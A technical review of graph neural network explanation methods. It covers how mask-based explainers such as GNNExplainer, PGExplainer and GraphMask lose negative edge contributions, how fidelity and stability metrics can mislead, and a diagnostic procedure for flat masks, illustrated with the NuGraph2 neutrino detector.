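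Published work also mixes the two scales. In *Towards simplified graph neural networks for identifying cancer driver genes*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GNNExplainer to find groups of interacting genes behind their model's predictions. Their formula applies the sigmoid to the mask during training, but they describe the raw mask entries as reflecting edge significance and keep every edge whose raw entry is at least θ.

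Edges can be selected by applying a cut-off to the logits, because every cut-off on the logits has an equivalent on the mask values. But the same number is a different cut-off on each scale. A cut-off of 0.5 on the logits corresponds to a mask value of 0.62, while a cut-off of 0.5 on the mask values corresponds to a logit of 0. The original paper, *GNNExplainer*, is ambiguous about which scale it uses, because it multiplies the graph by σ(M) and then removes "low values in M", which could refer to either.

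The lost signs may matter more in this application, because Li and colleagues designed their model for networks in which interacting genes often belong to different classes. A link to a gene that doesn't drive cancer could well lower the model's score for its neighbour, and the threshold would remove that link along with the irrelevant ones. In lung cancer, the method found separate groups around the genes MET and ALK, with three genes in common. Those groups may show which interactions supported the predictions, but not which ones counted against them.

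### Methods that discard signs by choice

GNNExplainer loses signs as a side effect of its objective and range, but some gradient methods remove them deliberately. The saliency map in Llorente and colleagues' comparison takes the absolute value of the gradient for each of a neighbour's features and averages the results. Llorente and colleagues criticise Pope and colleagues' earlier graph version for keeping only positive gradients, because they hold that a gradient's absolute value measures importance, whatever its sign.

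That definition is reasonable for measuring how sensitive the prediction is to a neighbour. It does not measure the edge's contribution, and the missing sign is only one reason. In the five-edge node, the gradient for every neighbour's features is the same pair of weights, 1 and −0.5, so the saliency map gives all five neighbours a score of 0.75, including the irrelevant one. The edge gradient avoids this because it also depends on the features each neighbour sends.

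Two of the methods compared, deconvnet and guided backpropagation, clip negative gradients inside the network. With self-loops, their results were almost identical to those of the saliency map. Llorente and colleagues suggest that differences between such methods build up over many layers, and their networks had only two layers. All the gradient methods took absolute values at the end, so the experiment did not test whether keeping the sign would have helped.

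Li and Saúde discard negative values at the last step instead. They calculate the gradient for each edge weight, replace negative gradients with zero, divide by the largest value and keep the top k edges. The five-edge node would get scores of 1, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. These scores preserve the relative sizes of the positive contributions, which GNNExplainer's best mask does not, but negative and irrelevant edges both score 0.

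In the same paper, signs can disappear before training. Li and Saúde use graphs with weighted edges, such as payments between banks, and when some weights are negative, they rescale the weights to a positive interval such as 0 to 1. If the original weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of −0.8 becomes 0.1 and a weight of zero becomes 0.5. An edge's weight and its contribution to a prediction can have different signs, since a negative connection may support a class. But after rescaling, even an explainer that keeps the sign of every contribution will show the user a graph with only positive connections.

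## Sampled, binary and predicted masks

Later explainers redesign GNNExplainer's mask. Some draw the mask values at random during training, some allow only 0 and 1, and some train a second network to predict the mask. Most of these designs try to fix the fact that GNNExplainer trains its mask by running the GNN on graphs that cannot exist. Few aim to recover negative contributions.

### Introduced evidence

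A chemical bond is either present or absent, but a mask value of 0.6 passes on 60 per cent of the bond's message. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of explainers, calls this the "introduced evidence" problem. Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input and so distort the explanation.

For example, the earlier edge that adds 3ω − 2ω² to the score adds the most, 1.125, when its mask value ω is 0.75. In a real graph, it adds 0 if absent and 1 if present. The best mask value therefore depends on how the GNN responds to an input that it would never receive in use.

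Masking also weakens messages, and the loss grows with each layer. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *NICE* and found that the GNN's internal representation shifted even when they masked graphs with the known correct edges instead of learned scores. A better ranking of edges would therefore not solve the problem, and neither would a binary mask, which removes some messages entirely.

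Their remedy fills the missing part of each message with noise:

new message = √ω · message + √(1 − ω) · noise

The noise has the same length as the message but a random direction, so the squared length stays the same on average. On a task that involves counting the rings in a molecule, masking with the correct edges reduced the predicted class's probability by 0.57 on a normalised scale. Using noise instead of zeros cut this reduction to 0.02. On a related task, it cut the reduction from 0.36 to 0.14.

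NICE still loses the contributions of negative edges. Its training loss penalises a fall in the predicted class's probability but not a rise, and it adds a penalty for every unit of ω, so it does not penalise replacing a negative edge with noise. The method then multiplies each edge's ω by an average gradient to get the final score, which could in principle be negative but is 0 when ω = 0.

### Drawing the mask at random

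A more common way to avoid fractional values is to draw each mask value from a binary concrete distribution:

s = σ( (m + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ )

Here m is the mask logit, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. At any temperature, s exceeds one half with probability σ(m), so the logit still represents a probability of keeping the edge. Lower temperatures push the draws closer to 0 or 1. For an edge with a logit of 0, the share of draws between 0.1 and 0.9 is 80 per cent at τ = 1, 50 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 11 per cent at τ = 0.1.

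Low temperatures give the GNN nearly real graphs but make training noisier, because the slope of s with respect to the logit, s(1 − s)/τ, is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few.

PGExplainer uses this kind of sampling, although its mask stays fractional, as *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) points out. GNNExplainer does not sample masks during training, although some accounts say it does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), for example, describes GNNExplainer's edge mask as using Gumbel softmax, a technique closely related to PGExplainer's.

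The hard concrete distribution stretches s over a slightly wider interval, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With that interval, a temperature of 0.5 and a logit of 0, about 23 per cent of draws are exactly 0, about 23 per cent are exactly 1, and the rest fall between them.

### What sampling does to the best mask

Suppose the draws were always exactly 0 or 1, and let p be the probability of keeping an edge. The average loss is then

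p · (average loss with the edge) + (1 − p) · (average loss without it)

where both averages run over the random states of the other edges. This is a straight line in p, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless the two losses are equal. A size penalty on p is also a straight line and does not change this. The result holds for any GNN, however nonlinear. The edge that adds 3ω − 2ω² would end at 1 instead of 0.75, because the GNN would never receive three quarters of its message.

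Perfect sampling would therefore eliminate introduced evidence, but it would also make saturated scores optimal. A saturated score is a reasonable guide to whether to keep an edge, but it does not show how much the edge matters. Negative contributions would still be lost, because the best probability for an edge that raises the loss on average is 0.

Sampling makes it easier for a saturated logit to recover, but the final scores remain just as crowded near 1. With binary concrete noise at a temperature of 1, some draws land in the steep part of the sigmoid. For the same gradient, a logit of 5 then changes about 8 times more slowly than a logit of 0, compared with 38 times more slowly without sampling.

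Illuminati, an explainer for cybersecurity, can crowd them further. He, Ji and Huang (2023), in *ILLUMINATI*, trained it with hard concrete masks and defined the final score as σ(m/τ). A logit of 1 gives 0.73 at a temperature of 1 but 0.88 at 0.5. (Their formula also swaps the conditions on the two ends of the stretched interval. Code that followed them literally would delete the edges with the highest logits.)

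The method uses masks for edges and for each feature of each node, and combines them into node scores. He et al. used it on networks that detect flaws in program code and smart contracts, and counted how often the highest-scoring nodes alone gave the original prediction.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Illuminati, edge masks only | Illuminati, all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 81.3% | 84.9% | 83.4% | 93.4% |
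| Infinite loop | 72.0% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Double free | 81.7% | 90.1% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Use after free | 74.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 80.8% |
| Null pointer | 85.0% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Average | 79.0% | 83.6% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

With edge masks only, Illuminati did no better on average than GNNExplainer. Its advantage probably comes from the feature masks rather than the sampling, although the two methods also differ in how they turn edge scores into node scores.

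The method's goal also favours deleting negative evidence, because He and colleagues assume that a good subgraph should have a prediction probability "close to or even higher than" the original.

### One predictor for many graphs

PGExplainer trains one small network on many graphs instead of a separate logit for every edge. The network takes the GNN's representations of an edge's two nodes and predicts the probability of keeping that edge. PGExplainer retains the size and entropy penalties (*MPGE*, 2026).

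Sharing a predictor removes the random starting logits that make GNNExplainer's scores vary. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measured the effect on molecules with interchangeable parts, such as two identical groups in symmetric positions. GNNExplainer's scores for such parts differed by 0.14 to 0.17 on the paper's asymmetry measure, while the scores of gradient methods differed by about two billionths. A predictor should also score interchangeable edges equally once the sampling noise is off, because it receives the same inputs for both. Even with equal scores, explanations limited to a fixed number of elements showed only one of two interchangeable groups in 4.8 to 36.7 per cent of the paper's cases.

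A shared predictor can still learn to delete negative edges. PGExplainer's inputs come from the GNN's last layer, so they already reflect the prediction. In the two-colour network, the last-layer representation of the explained node shows which class the network favours, so the predictor can learn to delete blue edges at red nodes and red edges at blue nodes. Deleting these edges lowers PGExplainer's loss, as it does GNNExplainer's.

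Comparisons of PGExplainer and GNNExplainer disagree. Luo and colleagues tested them on eight molecular datasets with known answers, using AUC, the probability that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one. PGExplainer averaged 73.8 per cent and GNNExplainer 63.7, where 50 is chance. But *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite on citation networks. For a graph convolutional network on Cora, PGExplainer's explanations preserved the predicted class in 51 per cent of cases and GNNExplainer's in 89 per cent.

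### GraphMask and the black and blue edges

GraphMask also trains a shared predictor, but it withholds the final prediction from it. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* introduced the method, which gives each edge a separate gate ω in every layer:

new message = ω · message + (1 − ω) · b

Each layer has its own learned baseline message b. The gates follow a hard concrete distribution. A gate's score is the probability that it is not exactly 0, since even a slightly open gate could leak information. By the end of training, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1.

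GraphMask also has a different objective from GNNExplainer. It keeps as few gates open as possible while the output stays within a set tolerance of the original. The objective does not reward raising the predicted class's probability.

The paper tested the method on a toy task. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, and each edge to the centre has one of several colours. Given two colours, say black and blue, a one-layer GNN must decide whether there are more black edges than blue ones. The GNN got every example right. For the answer "more black", black edges contribute positively, blue edges contribute negatively and the rest are irrelevant. A faithful explanation should mark every black and blue edge, because the GNN has to count both.

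| Method | Marked edges that are relevant | Relevant edges that the method marks |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, trained on each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained across many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

GNNExplainer typically kept a single black edge. One black edge and no blue ones still gives "more black", so keeping other edges only adds to the size penalty. If black edges do not outnumber blue ones, the mask can delete every edge and the answer is still right. The paper calls this hindsight bias, meaning that the search starts from the answer and finds the smallest set of edges that produces it, whether or not the GNN reached the answer that way.

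The version trained across many graphs cannot do this. Its predictor receives only the message and the current states of the two nodes, so it gives all edges of the same colour the same gate. If it closed the gates on all blue edges, a graph with two black and five blue edges would be wrongly classified as "more black". To get both kinds of graph right, the predictor has to leave the gates open for both colours.

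The separately trained version of GraphMask had the same kind of gates, baseline and objective but found only 26.2 per cent of the relevant edges. So most of the improvement comes from training across graphs, and the near-binary gates contribute little by themselves.

The blue edges now stand out from the irrelevant ones, but they look the same as the black edges. A user would see that the blue edges matter and might well conclude that they support "more black".

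The paper also applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by combining information from several documents. Disabling the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the top layer. Yet GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3 per cent of its total score, and GraphMask trained separately on each example placed 0.4 per cent of its retained edges there. GraphMask trained across examples kept 27 per cent of all edges, most of them in the bottom layer, and changed accuracy by only 0.4 per cent.

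GraphMask did less well on the node classification tasks in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of explainers. It scored 0.43 on edge pertinence, one of the benchmark's quality measures. GNNExplainer scored 0.54, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, scored 0.87.

### Masks made only of zeros and ones

Zorro, by Funke and colleagues, selects whole nodes and features without using a sigmoid or gradients. It replaces all other feature values with random values from the dataset and leaves the edges in place. It then measures the share of 100 random replacements for which the GNN still predicts the original class. At each step, it adds the node or feature that raises this share most, and stops when the share passes a threshold such as 85 per cent.

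Zorro can include a node with a negative contribution in its explanation. Suppose a GNN adds one value from each of two neighbours and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. The values are 2 and −1, and random replacements are −3, −1 or 2 with equal probability. Fixing only the first neighbour preserves the class in two cases out of three, because replacing the second value with −3 flips it. Fixing both neighbours preserves the class every time. Zorro therefore also selects the neighbour with −1, because fixing its value rules out −3, and gives both neighbours a mask value of 1.

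Funke and colleagues also measured how evenly each method, including GNNExplainer, spreads its scores. They divided each mask by its sum and computed the entropy, which is highest when all scores are equal.

| Dataset | Features | Highest possible entropy | GNNExplainer | Zorro, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 1.91–3.51 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 8.22 | 8.21 | 1.81–3.67 |
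| PubMed | 500 | 6.21 | 6.21 | 1.52–2.38 |

GNNExplainer's feature masks were almost perfectly uniform, with the same entropy for all four architectures tested, so they gave users almost no information about which features mattered. Zorro's lowest entropy on Cora was 1.91, which corresponds to about seven selected features out of 1,433.

Binary masks avoid flat scores by not representing degrees of importance. They also require a search, which in Zorro takes many more runs of the GNN as the number of nodes or features grows.

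Two designs from 2026 use binary explanations in other ways. *MPGE* learns a fractional mask to rank the edges of a molecule but evaluates only the final subgraph, in which every edge is fully in or out. *Beyond Soft Masks* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improves on methods that mix two graphs, such as *MixupExplainer* (2023), which joins an explanation to the supposedly irrelevant part of another graph so that the GNN receives something closer to a complete graph. With a fractional mask, some irrelevant material leaks into the mixture, because an irrelevant edge with a mask value of 0.2 still sends a fifth of its message. Yin and colleagues instead use graph pooling, which groups nodes, to extract a discrete subgraph, and then swap whole structures between graphs. They report state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data. Their method addresses the leak from irrelevant edges but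 does not show which edges opposed the prediction.

### A distribution for each mask value

BetaExplainer learns a probability distribution over each edge's mask value instead of a single number. Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *BetaExplainer*, chose the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b:

density at ω ∝ ωᵃ⁻¹ (1 − ω)ᵇ⁻¹

At each step the method draws a mask, runs the GNN on the weighted graph and adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to the original. It can then report each score and its uncertainty.

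The team started both parameters below 1 on every dataset, which makes the density highest near 0 and 1. But with both parameters at 0.5, about 59 per cent of draws still fall between 0.1 and 0.9, so introduced evidence remains.

The objective is to match the original output, so it rewards deleting negative edges less than GNNExplainer's objective does. But any negative edge the method keeps gets a high positive score. A narrow distribution around 0.9 would show confidence that the edge matters, but not whether its contribution is positive or negative.

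Sloneker and colleagues compared BetaExplainer with GNNExplainer on seven simulated datasets. On five of them, BetaExplainer matched the GNN's original output more closely and agreed better with the known answers, though the improvement in agreement was significant on only two. On the remaining two datasets, which simulate gene activity with many zeros, BetaExplainer's balance of correct and missed edges was significantly better. BetaExplainer was slower, taking 11.2 seconds for 50 steps on the basic dataset, compared with 2.1 seconds for GNNExplainer.

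The GNNExplainer baseline may have barely trained. On the first five datasets it ran for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which lets Adam move a logit by only about 0.002. In PyTorch Geometric, the starting logits for the basic dataset's 13,202 nodes would have a standard deviation of 0.012, about six times that movement, so the final ranking would mostly reflect the random initialization. Sloneker and colleagues say they chose the settings that performed best, but we can learn little from the comparison about how a fully trained mask would have performed.

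### Networks that compute their own masks

Some GNNs contain masks of their own, which users may read as explanations. The GraphMask paper examined a GNN that labels the roles of words in a sentence and multiplies every message by a sigmoid gate. The gates averaged 0.16, so they would make almost every message look unimportant. But removing the 42 per cent of messages with the lowest gates cut the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 16.1 per cent. GraphMask removed 96 per cent of the messages and cut the score by only 0.62 per cent. The gates evidently adjusted the scale of the messages, and the later weights could compensate for a small gate.

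Self-interpretable GNNs build the explanation into the model. They compute a mask value between 0 and 1 for each edge and then predict from the masked graph, with both parts trained together. The mask should therefore be closer to what the model uses. But if the model receives its own masked graph as input, it may produce a different mask.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this inconsistency to message passing. The first mask changes the messages, which change the node representations that the model uses to compute the second mask. Scores for edges in the known correct explanation mostly stay stable, while scores for some other edges shift. They hypothesize that the model learns a stable signal, high or low, for some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings.

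They use the shift to correct the scores:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η · |first score − second score|) · first score )

With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 falls to 0.4. An edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and so ranks higher. The correction requires one more run of the model and adds 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time. It improved AUC in all 16 combinations of four model types and four datasets. The largest gain, from 83.5 to 87.4 per cent, was for a graph attention network on a dataset of molecules with benzene rings. Several other models were already above 98 per cent and had little room to improve.

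The correction removes unstable high scores but can only lower a score. Tai and colleagues call edges with stable low scores "negative-signal edges". The term is easy to misread because such an edge may either count against the prediction or have no effect on it.

### The designs compared

Every mask in the table stays between 0 and 1, so none can express a negative contribution.

| Design | What the GNN receives | Saturation | Negative edges |
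|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Messages blended with noise | Avoids shrinking messages; final scores come from gradients | Lost |
| PGExplainer | Random fractions from a shared predictor | Eases training; high scores still crowd | Usually lost |
| Illuminati | Random fractions, some exactly 0 or 1 | Eases training; a low temperature crowds scores further | Lost |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | Nearly binary gates with a learned baseline | Intended | Kept, but look positive |
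| Zorro | Selected nodes and features, random values elsewhere | No sigmoid; only two possible scores | Sometimes kept, but look positive |
| *Beyond Soft Masks* | A discrete subgraph joined to parts of another graph | Only in or out | No sign |
| BetaExplainer | Random fractions from a learned distribution | Starting distribution favours 0 and 1 | May be kept, but look positive |
| Tai and colleagues' correction | The model's own masked graph | Lowers unstable scores only | No sign |

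## When an explanation looks uninformative

A mask with every edge near 0.5 gives a user almost no information, and one with three edges at 1 and forty at 0 may not give much more. The network, the explainer or the training settings could be responsible, and the mask looks the same in each case. Researchers usually check such an explanation by measuring its fidelity, the change in the model's output when they keep only the explanation or remove it.

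### Fidelity on the five-edge node

Let p be the probability of the class that the network predicts from the full graph. Then

Fidelity− = p(full graph) − p(explanation only)

Fidelity+ = p(full graph) − p(graph without the explanation)

and a benchmark averages each over many predictions. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, call an explanation sufficient if its Fidelity− is close to 0, because the explanation alone leads to the prediction. They call it necessary if its Fidelity+ is close to 1, because the prediction changes without it.

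The table applies both formulas to the five-edge node, where p is 0.731 on the full graph. For a fractional mask, "the rest" is the complement, in which each edge has weight 1 − ω.

| Explanation | Score of the explanation | Score of the rest | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mask: +2 and +0.5 edges at 1, others at 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.193 | 0.549 |
| All four edges that affect the score | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |
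| Mask from a default run with Adam | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.073 | 0.332 |
| Every edge at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The best mask scores very well on both measures, but it hides two edges that count against the prediction, and hiding them improves its scores. An explanation that included all four edges that affect the prediction would be more complete, but its Fidelity+ would be less than half as high.

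In the linear network, Fidelity− is negative only if the omitted contributions add up to less than zero, so the value of −0.193 is a clue that the explanation is missing negative contributions. But researchers usually treat a lower value as better, and the value does not identify the edges responsible. It also moves closer to zero as the network becomes more confident. If the full score were 6, omitting edges that contribute −1.5 in total would give a Fidelity− of only −0.002.

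PyTorch Geometric's `torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity` can remove the clue altogether because it counts changed labels instead of changes in probability. Here, the best mask keeps the predicted class and its complement reverses it, so Fidelity− is 0 and Fidelity+ is 1. *GraphFramEx* combines the two in a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which reaches its maximum of 1 in this case. The framework treats explanations as positive weights and leaves the negative effects of edges to future work.

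A measure that penalises any change in the prediction does better on this example. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) uses 1 − e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Lower values are better, so the more complete four-edge explanation, which scores 0, ranks above the best mask, which scores 0.16. But keeping only the +2 edge at half strength would also score 0, because it too reproduces the original score.

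### The NuGraph2 case

Voetberg and colleagues encountered flat masks in particle physics. Their network, NuGraph2, classifies signals from a liquid-argon neutrino detector. Charged particles knock electrons loose from the argon, and the electrons drift to three planes of wires that record the tracks from different angles. Each recorded pulse, or hit, is a node in the graph. Delaunay triangulation joins the hits in each plane into a net of triangles, and "nexus" nodes connect hits in different planes that come from the same point in space.

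The network separates neutrino hits from background with 98 per cent accuracy and sorts hits into five particle categories with 95 per cent accuracy. To find out why it occasionally mislabels a whole track, the team extended PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer to train six masks together, one for the edges in each plane and one for the links between each plane and the nexus nodes. They ran a base version and others whose loss covered only the hits of one particle category, only correctly classified hits, or only incorrectly classified hits.

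They selected 16 graphs with particularly bad errors to inspect each explanation by eye. The fidelities below come from one event, in which the network misidentified the middle one of three tracks along its whole length.

| Hits in the loss | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| All (base version) | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Highly ionising particles | 0.951 | 0.948 |
| Minimum ionising particles | 0.951 | 0.948 |
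| Showers | 0.952 | 0.949 |
| Michel electrons | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Diffuse | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Correctly classified | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| Incorrectly classified | 0.960 | 0.955 |

A good explanation has a Fidelity− near 0, so every version failed. The characterization score for the base version would be about 0.08 out of 1. When the team coloured the edges by importance, the colours were nearly uniform, and they judged the method unusable for this network.

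### Redundant edges

Voetberg and colleagues suspect that the graph has too many redundant edges. If several edges carry the same information, none of them matters much individually, and there is no basis for a mask to score one higher than another. Molecules can pose a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid reason to classify a molecule as mutagenic, so they compare an explanation with every valid one and count the best match.

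To test the idea, the NuGraph2 team changed the graphs and measured how well the network classified hits. Rewiring all the edges at random, shuffling only their endpoints and dropping edges at random all gave worse results than the original graph. Limiting the number of edges per node worked much better. A limit of 20 did not significantly reduce performance, and the reduction with a limit of 12 was very small. At each crowded node, the team sorted the edges by length and took an even sample, which kept both short and long ones.

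About 30 per cent of nodes had more than 12 edges, and for most graphs the limit removed about 13 per cent of all edges. The nodes with the most edges were usually isolated hits that the triangulation had connected to every hit along a track. The network can therefore do without some edges around these hubs. But the test kept most edges, and the poor results of random dropping suggest that many of them matter. A mask that reflected this pattern would have similar values around the hubs and varied values elsewhere.

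The paper also leaves unclear whether the team retrained the network on the pruned graphs. If they did, the test measures which parts of the graph a retrained network can do without, and these may differ from the parts the original network didn't use.

The fidelities fit redundancy poorly. If other edges can replace the explanation, removing it should leave the prediction intact, and if the explanation carries the shared information, keeping only the explanation should too. Both fidelities would then be near 0, but the reported values are near 1. By the paper's formulas, this means that almost every prediction changed in both tests. That is surprising, because even random guessing among five categories would repeat about one label in five. If the code instead recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same, the values would strongly support redundancy. The team has published the code,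 so readers can check which share it recorded.

### A mask that barely moved

A second hypothesis, inferred from how masks work rather than reported in the paper, is that every mask value is near one half. Every value of 1 − ω would then be near one half too, so the explanation and its complement would be almost the same graph and the two fidelities would have to agree. In the NuGraph2 table, they differ by at most 0.008. The figures also hardly depend on which hits the loss covered, and they are identical to three decimals for the two kinds of ionising particle.

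Weak messages could explain why both values are so high. NuGraph2 passes messages in five rounds, and a message halved at each of five edges arrives with about 3 per cent of its original strength. That loss could change the output drastically.

The close agreement between the two fidelities is suggestive but not conclusive. If masking destroys the prediction in both graphs, both fidelities approach 1 and can differ only slightly, whatever the mask looks like.

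A third possibility is that the masks had to explain too many hits at once. An edge may support the label of one hit and count against the label of another. The two effects then cancel in the loss, and the edge's logit may barely change even though the edge matters to both hits.

### Telling the causes apart

A few inexpensive tests on the same events would help to separate these hypotheses. The table shows what each would predict.

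| Test | Redundant edges | Training too short | Effects that cancel across hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of mask values | One narrow peak, not necessarily at 0.5 | One narrow peak at 0.5 | One narrow peak, not necessarily at 0.5 |
| Many more training steps | Different starts keep different edges, with similar losses | Edges separate, and different starts agree | Mask stays uninformative |
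| Signed gradients, one hit at a time | All small, or all nearly equal | Clearly uneven | Large, with opposite signs for different hits |
| Deleting edges in growing groups | Little change, then a sudden fall | Gradual fall | Depends on the hit |

The paper includes neither a histogram nor the number of training steps. A default run in PyTorch Geometric can move mask values as far as about 0.27 or 0.73, so a narrow peak at exactly 0.5 would suggest a shorter run, a lower learning rate or gradients that kept changing direction.

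A narrow peak near 0.27 would instead suggest that no single edge had much effect and the size penalty lowered the whole mask together. The complement mask would be near 0.73, so its messages would be much stronger and the two fidelities would probably not match so closely.

Users who try longer training should also watch the loss. If it is still falling at the end of the default run, that run was too short.

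A signed score such as the edge gradient compares edges without a mask. The gradient needs no training and starts from the full graph, so weak messages cannot affect it. If gradients differ widely between edges while the mask is flat, the network responds differently to different edges and the mask does not show this. Gradients near zero are harder to interpret because an edge may matter only when another is missing, as in the toy epidemic with two sick neighbours. Deleting edges in groups would reveal this.

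### What current metrics catch

Some quality measures reward flat masks. *Measuring What Matters* runs an explainer repeatedly on the same prediction and measures stability as

stability = 1 − ‖a − b‖ / 2

where a and b are the lists of edge scores from two runs, each rescaled to length 1. GNNExplainer's edge scores averaged 0.96 to 0.99 across the benchmark's four kinds of task, and the paper's guidelines call values of at least 0.95 suitable for regulatory reporting.

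Untrained masks would be about as stable. With PyTorch Geometric's random starting values, two such masks have a stability of about 0.95 in a graph of 100 nodes and 0.99 in a graph of 2,700, roughly the size of Cora. The scores all lie close to one half, so the rescaled lists are almost identical even if they rank the edges in unrelated orders. This could explain why GNNExplainer appears stable here even though Kosan and colleagues found that its ten highest-scoring edges often changed from run to run.

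The benchmark's measure of pertinence is much better at exposing an uninformative ranking. It deletes edges in descending order of score until the predicted class changes or it has deleted 100 edges. It then counts how often the output is strictly lower than after the same number of random deletions. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count as failures.

| Task | GNNExplainer, edges | Input×Gradient, edges | GNNExplainer, features |
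|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Node regression | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Edge classification | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, so for an edge weight of 1 the score is the edge gradient. The guidelines recommend a pertinence of at least 0.6, which GNNExplainer's edge masks reach on only one task. GNNExplainer backpropagates through the network, although according to the paper, explainers such as GNNExplainer have no access to the network's internals and must rely on noisy random perturbations. The noise more likely comes from random starting values and short training runs.

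The feature results show that a flat mask can still contain a useful ranking. Funke and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's feature masks on Cora were almost uniform. In this benchmark, which includes Cora among its node classification datasets, GNNExplainer's feature masks had an average pertinence of 0.90. The two studies may have used different settings, but pertinence depends only on the order of the scores, which tiny differences can determine.

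Pertinence doesn't detect lost signs. In the five-edge node, deleting the +2 edge changes the predicted class, so the test ends before it reaches a negative edge. A mask that ranks the +2 edge first scores 0.8 on average, whatever it does with the other four. (It misses a perfect score because one random order in five also starts with that edge, and the tie counts as a failure.)

Deletion tests also have a version of the introduced evidence problem, because the truncated graph may look unlike anything in the training data. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared real explainers with artificial ones. Random scores had the highest fidelity on one dataset, and scores that reversed the known correct answer had the highest fidelity on another.

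Their alternative deletes the top-scoring edges from every graph, fine-tunes the network on what remains and measures its accuracy. Fine-tuning lets the network adapt to the smaller graphs, so if accuracy still falls, the deleted edges probably held useful information. If edges are correlated, accuracy may hold steady at first and then drop suddenly, which is the pattern to look for in NuGraph2.

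GNNExplainer beat the gradient methods on this test, contrary to the pertinence results. The tasks differ, since *GInX-Eval* covers whole-graph classification and *Measuring What Matters* covers nodes and edges. The tests also measure different things, because a fine-tuned network may learn to use edges that the original ignored. *GInX-Eval* therefore reveals more about the information in the edges than about how the original network made its prediction.

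Explanations that researchers know to be wrong provide more direct evidence. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied self-explainable GNNs, also called self-interpretable GNNs. In one task, the network had to decide whether a graph contained more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contained one green node and one violet node, which were irrelevant to the answer.

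The researchers trained networks to give the green node as the explanation for one class and the violet node for the other. Accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent, so the networks must have used the red and blue nodes, which the explanations left out. On this task, Fidelity− rejected only 12 to 32 per cent of the false explanations and Fidelity+ only 15 to 27 per cent. Some normally trained networks also produced similar explanations.

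They propose a stricter check, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation, adds back different selections of the omitted material and measures the largest change in the prediction. With 50 selections per graph, it rejected 48 to 49 per cent of the false explanations on the colour task. On a molecule dataset it rejected 94 to 97 per cent, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for Fidelity+.

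An explanation with either of these faults could still pass this test. In the five-edge node, adding any of the omitted edges back to the best mask gives a score between 1.0 and 2.5, so the predicted class never changes. The test also cannot detect irrelevant material inside an explanation. One network trained on sentences always returned the whole graph as its explanation, and the test rejected none of these explanations.

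A good score on one metric is weak evidence that an explanation is good. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) adds that fidelity and sparsity often fail to show whether an explanation identifies the true causes.

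### A short diagnostic procedure

These steps apply to both flat and all-or-nothing masks, and the early ones cost least.

1. Check the network's accuracy. If it is near chance, there may be nothing to explain. If the loss covers many nodes, explain one node at a time.
2. Plot the raw mask values before any rescaling or thresholding. Multiply the learning rate by the number of steps to estimate how far a logit could have moved.
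3. Compute the signed edge gradients on the full graph. Uneven gradients beside a flat mask point to a training problem. In an all-or-nothing mask, the gradients can separate the edges at 0 into those that probably oppose the prediction, those with little effect and those that support it but were not needed.
4. Train for ten times as many steps from the same starting values, then repeat from several other starts. Compare both the top edges and the final losses.
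5. If the mask is all-or-nothing, set the entropy penalty to zero and train again. An edge that drops from near 1 to near 0 probably owed its high score to that penalty.
6. Delete edges one at a time and then in groups. If single deletions do nothing but a group deletion changes the prediction, the edges are redundant.
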